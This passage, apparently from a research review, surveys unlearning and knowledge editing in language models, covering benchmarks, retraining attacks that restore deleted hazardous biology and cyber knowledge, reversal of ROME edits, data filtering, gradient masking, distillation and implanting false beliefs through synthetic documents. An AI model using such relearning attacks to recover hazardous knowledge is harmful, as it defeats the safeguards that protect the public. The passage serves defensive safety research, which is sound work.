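Deletion also affects knowledge beyond its target. In *RippleBench* (2025), Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues measured how far this effect extends in Llama-3-8B models that had unlearned hazardous biology. They started from 584 topics in the WMDP questions, ranked Wikipedia articles by similarity to each topic, and generated about 353,000 questions at increasing distances from the topics. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the nearest articles cover anthrax as a weapon and the bacterium itself, and more distant ones cover unrelated attacks.

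All eight unlearning methods reduced accuracy most near the target. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance from the target. Accuracy stayed low even for remote topics with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, and with TAR, a method designed to resist tampering. The curve of accuracy against distance seemed to depend more on the method than on the model. ELM produced nearly the same curve in four model families, and RMU did so in the two where the researchers tested it.

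The same models also under-forgot, doing much worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the closest topics. An evaluator who tested only on WMDP could therefore conclude that a model had lost its knowledge of a subject when it had mostly lost the ability to answer those questions.

Editing methods, like unlearning methods, can severely damage the knowledge a model is meant to retain. ROME did so when used for deletion, and Li and colleagues found that MEMIT could make a model unusable in the same way.

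### Forgetting narrowly and retaining broadly

To measure both failures of deletion, researchers have to specify exactly what the model should lose and what it should keep. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that forgetting and retaining need different kinds of generalisation. The deletion covers only a few facts, but it has to hold for every way of asking about them. Nobody can list everything else the model knows, so training on a small sample of it has to protect the rest.

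Their benchmark, SUITE, covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each has 25 facts to forget. For the fact that Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, the questions take three forms:

- **Direct:** how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart.
- **Reverse:** which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
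- **Indirect:** how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened.

Indirect questions appear only in the test. Every question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them reveals it.

Up to 16 tiers of questions are progressively less related to the topic. The closest tier contains questions about the shuttle Challenger but not the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. Other questions share only the form of the forget questions (how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres) or only their words (the depth of the Challenger Deep). The five most distant tiers are also absent from training.

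Peleg and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B on a narrow dataset that contained only direct questions about the Challenger disaster and a limited retain set. They then trained it on SUITE's wider data. The table shows the percentage of Challenger facts the model still revealed and the percentage of retain questions it answered correctly.

| Method | Narrow data: revealed by direct questions | Narrow data: revealed by any question | Narrow data: retained | SUITE data: revealed by any question | SUITE data: retained |
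|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 92 | 100 | 51.1 | 100 | 51.1 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0 | 16 | 23.8 | 4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 40.8 | 12 | 39.8 |
| PDU (constrained optimisation) | 12 | 92 | 39.5 | 36 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 46.9 | 100 | 49.8 |
| JensUn (training towards a refusal) | 0 | 12 | 45.7 | 0 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 47.1 | 0 | 50.5 |

With narrow data, RMU seemed to have deleted nearly all the facts, but reverse questions still recovered every one. NPO and PDU also failed mainly on reverse questions, and edits often fail on them too.

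The narrow data also caused over-forgetting. Before deletion, the model answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle itself. Afterwards, it answered none with four of the six methods and at most 16% with the other two. The word "Challenger" alone could trigger the deletion. The RMU model repeated "Answer" when asked which letter in the word is the first to appear a second time. This happened whenever the word had a capital C, but not when it was in lower case.

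The wider data greatly reduced under-forgetting for NPO and PDU, even though the algorithms stayed the same. So how far a deletion spreads depends on the training examples as well as the loss, just as the variety of synthetic documents determined how widely a model used an inserted claim. The tests share most of their categories with SUITE's training data, so part of the improvement probably comes from training on similar questions.

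In a harder test, the researchers deleted all four topics one after another. These are the results for the same Llama model, in percentages averaged over the topics:

| Method | Deleted facts still revealed | Closest retained facts | MMLU | Gibberish answers about deleted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 95 | 44.0 | 58.0 | 0.4 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 38 | 17.3 | 57.2 | 84.1 |
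| NPO | 29 | 24.0 | 58.2 | 25.3 |
| PDU | 33 | 30.7 | 58.5 | 79.6 |
| JensUn | 14 | 25.3 | 58.9 | 77.2 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 38.7 | 57.8 | 0.0 |

MMLU scores barely changed with any method, even where the model lost about half of its knowledge of the facts closest to the target. A general test like MMLU can detect a collapse like the one AlphaEdit caused in small Llama models, but it can miss damage concentrated in closely related facts.

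JensUn++, the researchers' own method, trains the model to give a fluent refusal, even after it has begun to state the old answer. It also keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones on questions whose answers it should retain, and rescales the forgetting update so that neither objective dominates. JensUn++ was the most precise deletion method in this benchmark, but it is also an insertion because it specifies a new answer. It still reduced knowledge of the closest facts by up to 9.4 percentage points in the three models tested.

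### Deleted facts that remain inferable

Even a deletion that works for every phrasing can leave enough related knowledge to reconstruct the fact. *GONE* (2026) calls this reasoning leakage and treats it and over-forgetting as the two main failures of unlearning. If unlearning removes the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but leaves the facts that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters, the deleted fact is easy to infer.

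Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness* (not the 2026 paper with the same main title). They deleted 200 facts from each of two models and collected the related facts that each model still affirmed. A stronger model, o4-mini, rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the deleted fact from those related facts alone. The researchers scored each deletion by how much this rating fell, where 1 means complete success.

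In most settings, the score was at least a fifth lower when the test included related facts than when it covered only the deleted fact. With NPO on Llama-3-8B, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.59, and 94% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. Gradient ascent with a retain loss scored 0.90 even with the related facts included, but only 18% of the answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same.

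These scores show a difference between insertion and deletion. After an insertion, every dependent fact has a correct new value, so a model could in principle get them all right. After a deletion, any supporting fact the model keeps can let someone infer the deleted one, but deleting the supporting fact too damages knowledge that may be useful and harmless in itself. The scores don't show that the old association is still in the weights, because the judge does the reasoning and the supporting facts may be ones the model was supposed to keep.

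## How easily each change is undone

A deleted fact can also come back without anyone inferring it. If the deletion only suppressed the fact, a little further training may be enough to restore the old answer, even when the training data don't contain it. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and so can customers of finetuning services.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors. Before unlearning, the model named *Le Petit Sultan* as one author's famous book. Afterwards, it answered "Tensor Law". Retraining the model on questions about the same authors that never mentioned *Le Petit Sultan* restored the original answer. When the unlearning had been brief, this kind of retraining recovered the omitted titles over 70% of the time, but it worked less well the longer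 the unlearning had lasted.

Hu and colleagues also took models that had unlearned hazardous biology and retrained them on general medical articles. In one example, retraining on two public articles raised GPT-4's rating of the model's answer from 1 to 8, its level before unlearning. Results like this are hard to interpret because the articles may have taught the model something relevant, although Hu and colleagues checked that they contained no direct answers.

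### Retraining on independent facts

Deeb and Roger designed a test that distinguishes recovering a deleted fact from learning it again. They delete a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another, then split the set at random into $T$, which an attacker may train on, and $V$, which the attacker never sees. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help predict when Pac-Man came out. If training on the first fact brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights.

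The test is a practical substitute for their definition of removal, $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$, under which the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ reveal nothing about the correct answer $Y$. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so they look at how well the best attack does. A good unlearning method $U$ keeps the following as low as possible:

$$\max_{\text{Attack}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\big)\right]$$

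High accuracy on $V$ shows that the information survived, but low accuracy shows only that this attack didn't recover it. For example, if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining might uncover the facts in $T$ and leave those in $V$ hidden.

Deeb and Roger used four datasets:

| Dataset | Example | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Pac-Man came out in 1980 | Pretraining |
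| MMLU, split into unrelated subjects | The moving coil circuit of a wattmeter should have high resistance | Pretraining |
| WMDP without overlapping questions | Linux's "seccomp" mode restricts a program's system calls | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | Finetuning |

They mainly tested Llama 3 8B with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%. The models unlearned the facts as plain statements, but the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, with 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$. The recovery rate is

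$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This is somewhat higher than the share of knowledge recovered, because it includes correct guesses, and a model that guesses among four options gets 25% right. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, or 81% of the original's lead over guessing. Most of the knowledge came back on either measure.

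Retraining often recovered the facts even when the unlearning had no retain loss, so the need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain the failure. With RMU on the Years dataset, recovery stayed high even at a strength that lowered accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%. Deeb and Roger also tested RepNoise, a method designed to resist finetuning. After they tried many learning rates and training lengths, the retrained RepNoise model did as well as the original model finetuned in the same way.

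Training on wrong answers is a way of deleting a fact by inserting false ones. For each question, the model learned statements that gave every incorrect option as the answer, so it learned several competing answers rather than one replacement. This lowered accuracy less than the other two methods did, and retraining undid it just as thoroughly, so the false answers did not make the true ones harder to recover. This is close to a direct comparison of insertion and deletion because all three methods were tested on the same facts with the same retraining.

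### Pretrained facts and random birthdays

For the birthdays, Deeb and Roger generated random names and years of birth, finetuned the model on them and then deleted them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient ascent with a retain loss and for training on wrong answers.

For comparison, Deeb and Roger took a model that never knew the birthdays and retrained it on $T$. Its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2%, which would count as a recovery rate of at least 31%, even if the original finetuned model had a perfect score. Since 35% is only slightly higher, the two methods left almost nothing that retraining could recover by this test.

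Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuning changes a model only superficially, which makes those changes easy to reverse. Another of their experiments suggests that it also matters which layers the deletion can change. They finetuned only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, until accuracy reached 98%. They then ran gradient ascent with a retain loss on only the second half, so the deletion could not change the weights trained on the birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on the deleted birthdays and was 82% on other people's. Retraining on some of the deleted birthdays then raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

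So the same basic method, applied to the same kind of fact, gave opposite results depending on whether the deletion could change the layers that held the fact. RMU normally changes only a few layers, which may also explain why it failed on the birthdays.

The birthday result deserves some caution. An earlier version of the dataset accidentally included a few names twice, with different birthdays, and with that version, retraining recovered the deleted information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient ascent and training on wrong answers. They don't explain why a few duplicates mattered so much. Retraining also recovered facts about the invented authors that Hu and colleagues used, who were likewise absent from pretraining, though in that experiment the retraining data was about the same authors, while the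 birthdays of different people are unrelated.

The difference between pretrained and finetuned facts may also come from the text they were learned from. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) finetuned models on facts about invented people and varied only how the training text expressed them. They then deleted some of the facts, either by gradient ascent or by subtracting the weight changes from overtraining on those facts. They scored each deletion by how well it separated the forget set from the retain set, where 0.5 means both faded at the same rate.

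Deletion was harder when the facts to forget had appeared in three wordings instead of one. It was easier when the facts to retain had appeared in three wordings, and also easier overall when this was true of all the facts. The hardest facts to delete were those learned from a passage that also contained facts to keep, such as a biography that gives a man's job, wife and children together. Scores for these facts were nearly always close to 0.5, compared with about 0.6 or more for facts learned separately. Giving each fact in a passage its own sentence helped, as did deleting everything in the passage.

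Pretraining text resembles the hard cases because it states a well-known fact in many wordings, usually alongside other facts, whereas a random birthday appears on its own. So how a fact is presented in training could matter as much as when the model is trained on it. But Wu and colleagues tested only finetuned facts, and they measured how hard the facts were to delete rather than how easily retraining restored them.

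### Deletions designed to last

Researchers have since tried to build deletion methods whose effects survive retraining. One is JensUn, the refusal-training method that did well on the SUITE benchmark. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) used it to delete 100 facts that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had learned in pretraining. The facts covered five historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the eruption of Krakatoa. The table shows the percentage of these facts that the model revealed after 400 steps of unlearning, in response to at least one of many phrasings of the question. Before unlearning, it revealed 76%.

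| Method | After deletion | After retraining on unrelated data | After retraining on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| Refusal training with KL divergence | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 1 | 3 | 3 |

RMU's deletions mostly survived here, although Deeb and Roger reversed them almost completely. Training on unrelated data or on the retain set is evidently a weaker attack than training on other deleted facts. Singh and colleagues also tried the stronger attack on JensUn. They retrained the model on the deleted facts from two topics and tested it on the other three, where 5% of the deleted facts came back after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. In another test, they deleted 20 facts about the Salem witch trials and retrained the model on up to ten of them. At most one of the others came back.

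JensUn and the version with KL divergence both train the model towards a refusal, but they differ in how hard each loss pushes. If $q$ is the probability of the next token of the refusal, the total push on the logits is

$$\text{KL: } 2(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{JensUn: } q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

When $q$ is 0.001, KL divergence pushes with a force of about 2 and JensUn with about 0.007. This gentler start lets JensUn train for longer without ruining the model's other answers, and the longer training seems to be part of why its unlearning lasts. After 200 steps of unlearning with JensUn, retraining on the retain set raised the share of facts revealed to 23%, compared with 3% after 400 steps. But the KL version ended at 51% in both cases, so longer training can't be the whole explanation.

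*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* traces fragility to the high-variance directions that unlearning mostly changes. Retraining often reversed over 90% of the change along these directions. The paper derives an approximation for the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction $k$:

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T_r$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,T_r = 1$, a direction with variance 4 recovers by 98%, and one with variance 0.04 by only 4%. Many texts share the high-variance directions, so retraining on some of the deleted facts also moves the model back along those directions for the other deleted facts.

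The paper's method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the leading directions from the vectors before it computes the unlearning loss. It works best with CIR, an earlier technique that removes leading directions from the gradients. The basic loss, MLP Breaking, trains the MLPs' outputs to point in directions unrelated to the original ones. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's percentage accuracy on $V$ after retraining in Deeb and Roger's test.

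| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, without retraining | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with both | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

With both techniques, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing, and MMLU scores fell by at most 1.3 points. CIR produced most of the improvement. MCU added a few points, but only when it removed the leading directions. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy on the cybersecurity questions at 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. These results are strong, but the test can't prove that the knowledge was removed, and a method designed to withstand this kind of retraining might still be vulnerable to another attack.

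### When the damage is permanent

Large enough changes do become permanent, but they usually destroy the model's other abilities too. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave Yi-6B 100 successive requests to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, using gradient ascent at different learning rates. They then retrained each resulting model on the forget set.

| Learning rate | Forget set: after unlearning | Forget set: after retraining | Retain set: after unlearning | Retain set: after retraining |
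|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. Recovery on the forget set is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the retraining used those texts. Recovery on the retain set is stronger evidence, because none of its texts were in the retraining data. At the lower learning rate, accuracy on the retain set rose from 6.2% to almost its original level, so the model had kept most of its abilities even when it appeared ruined.

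Xu and colleagues attribute this to how changes add up across layers. A small change near the output can disrupt the answers while leaving the internal vectors mostly unchanged. Large changes in many layers compound one another, and brief retraining can't reverse them. On the forget set, unlearning moved the vectors an average distance of 11.5 at the lower learning rate and 133 at the higher one. Retraining reduced these distances to 1.4 and 105.

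A developer wants the model to lose the forget set permanently, with little other damage. Xu and colleagues found one apparently permanent deletion, using WAGLE, which updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. But this retraining was a weaker attack than the one in their main experiments, where retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The deletion also reduced accuracy on the retain set by 14 points.

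### Taking an insertion back out

An insertion by ROME or a similar method can be easier to reverse than a deletion, because it leaves a recognisable mark in the weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first tried to identify the inserted answer from the edited matrix, without knowing the editor's prompt. They made 600 practice edits with known answers. For each edit, they put the edited matrix into the model, gave the model the same five meaningless tokens as input, and trained the other weights in one layer so that the model produced the inserted answer.

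This method identified the answer for 96.5% of new edits made with ROME in Llama 3 8B and 91.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. The figures were 91.2% and 87.5% for kinds of relation absent from the practice edits. However, the practice edits started from the model's original matrix, which a real investigator might not have.

Reversing an edit requires only the edited matrix. Its singular value decomposition is a sum of rank-one pieces, in order of size, and ROME's update is itself such a piece. It has to be large enough to make the new answer win, so it tends to end up among the biggest pieces. Youssef and colleagues dropped the biggest $k$ pieces and kept the rest:

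$$\tilde{W} = \sum_{i > k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The test covered 310 edits. In the table, a fact counts as restored if the model's next token is the same as before the edit.

| Model | Restored, $k=1$ | Still edited, $k=1$ | Restored, $k=15$ | Still edited, $k=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 7% | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 61% | 79% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 95% | 80% | 6% |
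| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 63% | 63% | 25% |

In GPT-2 XL, the biggest piece was almost identical to ROME's update. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several pieces, so the researchers had to drop more of them. In the toy memory, one update both inserted Paris and subtracted Seattle, so removing it takes out Paris and puts Seattle back. Such an insertion doesn't remove the old fact by Deeb and Roger's definition, because the fact can still be recovered from the weights without retraining.

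Dropping the biggest pieces undoes every edit in the matrix, including useful ones. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reverses chosen edits and leaves the others in place. Users must specify which facts to restore but don't need to know the original answers. The method uses the model with the biggest pieces removed as a rough guide to those answers. It learns which entries of the large singular vectors to shrink so that the model follows this guide on the chosen facts. A penalty discourages changes at other words in the prompt.

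They made 100 edits to Llama 3 8B and reversed 50 of them. The table shows how often the model's next token after the reversals matched the original model's on the 50 reversed facts and the edited model's on the other 50.

| Method | ROME: reversed facts | ROME: other edits | MEMIT: reversed facts | MEMIT: other edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | 28% | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Dropping the biggest pieces | 79% | 31% | 61% | 24% |
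| Editing the old answers back in | 76% | 91% | 59% | 77% |
| Selective reversal | 76% | 84% | 59% | 55% |

Selective reversal kept far more of the other edits than dropping whole pieces did. On this dataset, though, reinserting the old answers with AlphaEdit worked as well on the chosen facts and preserved more of the other edits. Selective reversal often preserved more of them on a second dataset, where edits more often shared a subject. ROME's edits, which sit in one layer, were generally easier to reverse than MEMIT's, which are spread over several.

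Inserting a fact with ROME seems to change mainly the first word of the answer. Jiang and colleagues made the edited model start its answer with the original model's first token, which the edited model never chose by itself on these prompts. About 54% of the tokens that followed matched the original model's, though some of that agreement is probably ordinary grammar.

### Further training on insertions and strengthened facts

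Reversing an edit by decomposing a matrix is a different test from retraining. Among studies of insertions, the closest match to Deeb and Roger's test is by Guo and colleagues, who retrained edited models on some athletes' true sports and recovered up to 63% of the other athletes' sports. Insertions can also fade without any attack. The invented facts that Davidson and colleagues inserted faded when training continued on unrelated facts.

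The debates that Slocum and colleagues staged don't show whether a claim inserted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) would survive retraining, because a debate doesn't change the model's weights. The claim might well last longer than a ROME edit, since SDF teaches it in many contexts, and Wu and colleagues found that varied wording makes a fact harder to delete. But retraining on the truth about half of a set of false claims might bring back the truth about the rest, as it did for the athletes. A developer who relies on an implanted belief would need to test for this.

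Even less is known about strengthening. Undoing it would mean training a model until a fact returned to its earlier probability, or until the model again failed on phrasings it had learned to handle. Nobody appears to have measured how much training that takes. Wu and colleagues made facts harder to delete by training on extra wordings of them, but the model saw those wordings when it first learned the facts. The extra wordings also increased the number of training texts per fact, so repetition may explain some of the effect.

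### Whether deletion is the more fragile change

There are two main explanations for why deletions are so easily undone. Deletion may be inherently less durable than insertion, because it has to block every route to an answer, while an attacker needs only one that still works. Or any small change made late in training, whatever its purpose, may be fragile compared with what the model learned in pretraining.

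Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. In Deeb and Roger's test, training on wrong answers didn't outlast gradient ascent, as it should have if having a new answer made a change last. Refusal training with KL divergence also gave the model a new answer, but over half of the deleted facts still came back. Retraining undid insertions by Guo and colleagues, and a matrix decomposition undid many of those made by ROME. JensUn is the best evidence that a replacement helps, but it and the KL version both train the model to refuse, so its advantage must come from something else.

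The birthday results support the same conclusion. The model had learned the birthdays late, and after two of the three methods deleted them, retraining recovered almost nothing. Deletion can therefore last when the knowledge didn't come from pretraining. The birthdays were also insertions, so the same result shows that a later change can undo an insertion almost completely.

These comparisons mostly come from separate studies, with different models, facts and amounts of retraining. The second explanation also needs correcting, because the size of a change doesn't determine whether it lasts. Gradient ascent severely damaged Yi-6B's performance on everything Xu and colleagues measured, but brief retraining repaired it. MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU barely affected general knowledge, yet most of the deleted facts stayed hidden after retraining.

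Where the change is made seems to matter more. The birthdays came back when the deletion couldn't reach the layers that held them. Retraining on other facts undid changes along high-variance directions because it pushes along the same directions. An ordinary loss depends only on the model's output, so training can lower it with whatever change is easiest, whether the aim is to delete a fact or insert one.

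## Choosing interventions for safety

Deeb and Roger took models whose knowledge of certain facts from pretraining had been deleted, and retrained them on some of those facts. The recovery rate for the other facts was at least 88%. A developer who wants to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model therefore has good reason to act during pretraining, before the knowledge is in the weights.

### Filtering the training data

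The simplest approach is to remove documents about the topic before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. A keyword list flagged documents with at least two suspect terms. The stricter filter discarded all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter, used in the last phase of training, kept the flagged documents that a small classifier labelled harmless, which added less than 1% to the total computation.

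The models trained on filtered data scored about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but scored near chance on the harder questions about biological threats. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of finetuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Finetuning on Wikipedia text didn't weaken them, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal vectors on hazardous text.

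Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two defences complement each other. However, none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens from training data instead of whole documents, which preserves more of the useful text around them. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

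A model with no knowledge of a subject might fail to recognise requests it should refuse. Earlier studies of toxic text found this problem, but Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did.

Every filter misses some documents. *DETER* (2026) therefore combines filtering with deletion by applying an opposing gradient to medical text during pretraining. In models with up to 1.03 billion parameters, applying this gradient to whole documents instead of selected tokens made medical ability harder to acquire through finetuning.

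Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. But filtering also withholds knowledge from people with a legitimate use for it, such as vaccine researchers. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) adds the political objection that whoever controls the training data can use the same method to remove any information they dislike.

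### Confining a topic to weights that can be deleted

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues introduced in December 2025, lets the model learn the unwanted topic, but only in weights that the developer can later delete:

1. Reserve a small part of the network for the topic. In the larger of their two experiments, this was one attention head out of 32 and 64 MLP neurons out of 4,096.
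2. Label some of the training text as on-topic or off-topic.
3. For on-topic text, set the gradients of all the other weights to zero, so that only the reserved weights learn from it.
4. For off-topic text, switch off the reserved part, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
5. For unlabelled text, train the whole network as usual.
6. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

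With ordinary gradient descent, the update for on-topic text is

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{reserved}} = -\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{reserved}}}\mathcal{L}, \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{other}} = 0$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual next-token loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The insertion itself determines where the knowledge goes, so the deletion needs no search and no loss of its own. The oracle method of Boglioni and colleagues had the same advantage of knowing where to look.

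The first experiment trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removed the Spanish. When 1% of the Spanish text had no label, SGTM removed Spanish better than filtering out the labeled 99% did, when the models compared were equally good at English. The result was close to that of a model that had seen no Spanish. However, the SGTM model learned English more slowly, and finished training about as good at it as the filtered model had been 80% of the way through.

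SGTM tolerates missing labels because unlabelled text mostly updates the weights reserved for its topic. Even without masking, Spanish text mostly changed the weights that had already specialised in Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label, yet the model's final knowledge of Spanish was only what an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens. This leakage decreased as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

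In their second experiment, Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a narrow filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At equal general knowledge, the SGTM model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model. Its general performance was what an ordinary model would reach with 5% less compute.

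They then finetuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. This took 50 steps after RMU, which pushes a trained model's internal vectors towards a random direction, and 350 after SGTM. The models trained on filtered data took 325 steps with the narrow filter and 350 with the strict one, so the SGTM model relearned biology about as slowly as models that had never trained on the biology articles. Its weaker general performance may explain part of the delay. The experiment measured only how well the models predicted text, because the models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities.

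Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several topics at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each topic to every MLP layer, and the developer can switch each module on or off after training. The developer could then include virology in a deployment for a vetted laboratory and leave it out of others. In an experiment on children's stories, they removed one story topic, and the GRAM model then predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model that was 61% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as the ordinary model at 65%.

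They also trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four specialised subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Switching off a module removed about as much knowledge as filtering did, and the removal resisted finetuning about as well. GRAM needed one training run, while filtering would have needed five. When half of the data had no labels, GRAM removed the topics better than filtering did.

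GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but the finetuning attack used only about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues note that larger models remained better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

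*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies gradient masking to an existing mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs. The masking confines new hazardous knowledge to removable experts, while training on general text lets the old copies in the other experts decay. But the attention layers and embeddings stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge they hold should remain.

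### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Filtering and SGTM can't be used on a model that has already been trained. For such models, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) proposes distillation, which means training one model (the student) to reproduce another's output probabilities.

Researchers began with a model of 100 million parameters that knew English and Korean, and another that had seen only English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were almost identical, and trained a randomly initialised student on the same outputs. They then finetuned the formerly bilingual model and the student on Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, while the student learned it about as slowly as the English model did. Training a model to behave as if it never knew something is therefore not enough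 to remove the knowledge, but training a randomly initialised model on the same outputs can produce that behaviour without the knowledge.

A developer rarely has such an English-only model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used an ordinary unlearning method to suppress Korean and distilled the suppressed model into a random student, which again slowed relearning. To save compute, they also tried starting from partly damaged weights:

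$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model remains. A larger $\alpha$ made the deletion more durable but required more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, this method matched the durability of filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining, and it required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, distillation also slowed relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88%. The researchers attribute this drop to too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original data contained.

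| Approach | Largest model tested | Relearning compared with a filtered model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 6.9 billion | – | Finding the documents, and losing useful text |
| SGTM | 254 million | About equal | About 5% of compute |
| GRAM | 5 billion | About equal under a small attack | Extra modules, and some labelled data |
| Distillation with noise | About 2 billion | About equal at best, in small models | 60% to 80% of the compute for retraining |

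For a new model, filtering has the strongest evidence because O'Brien and colleagues tested it with the most finetuning. SGTM and GRAM are more attractive when labels are unreliable or some users need the knowledge. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* asks a question that remains open for all the methods, since a capable enough model might work out the missing knowledge.

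### Overwriting hazardous knowledge with false beliefs

Instead of deleting hazardous knowledge, a developer could insert false information over it, so that anyone who gets past the model's refusals receives useless instructions. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, using four topics, including ricin and methamphetamine. They trained the model on synthetic documents, as Slocum and colleagues did in their SDF experiments.

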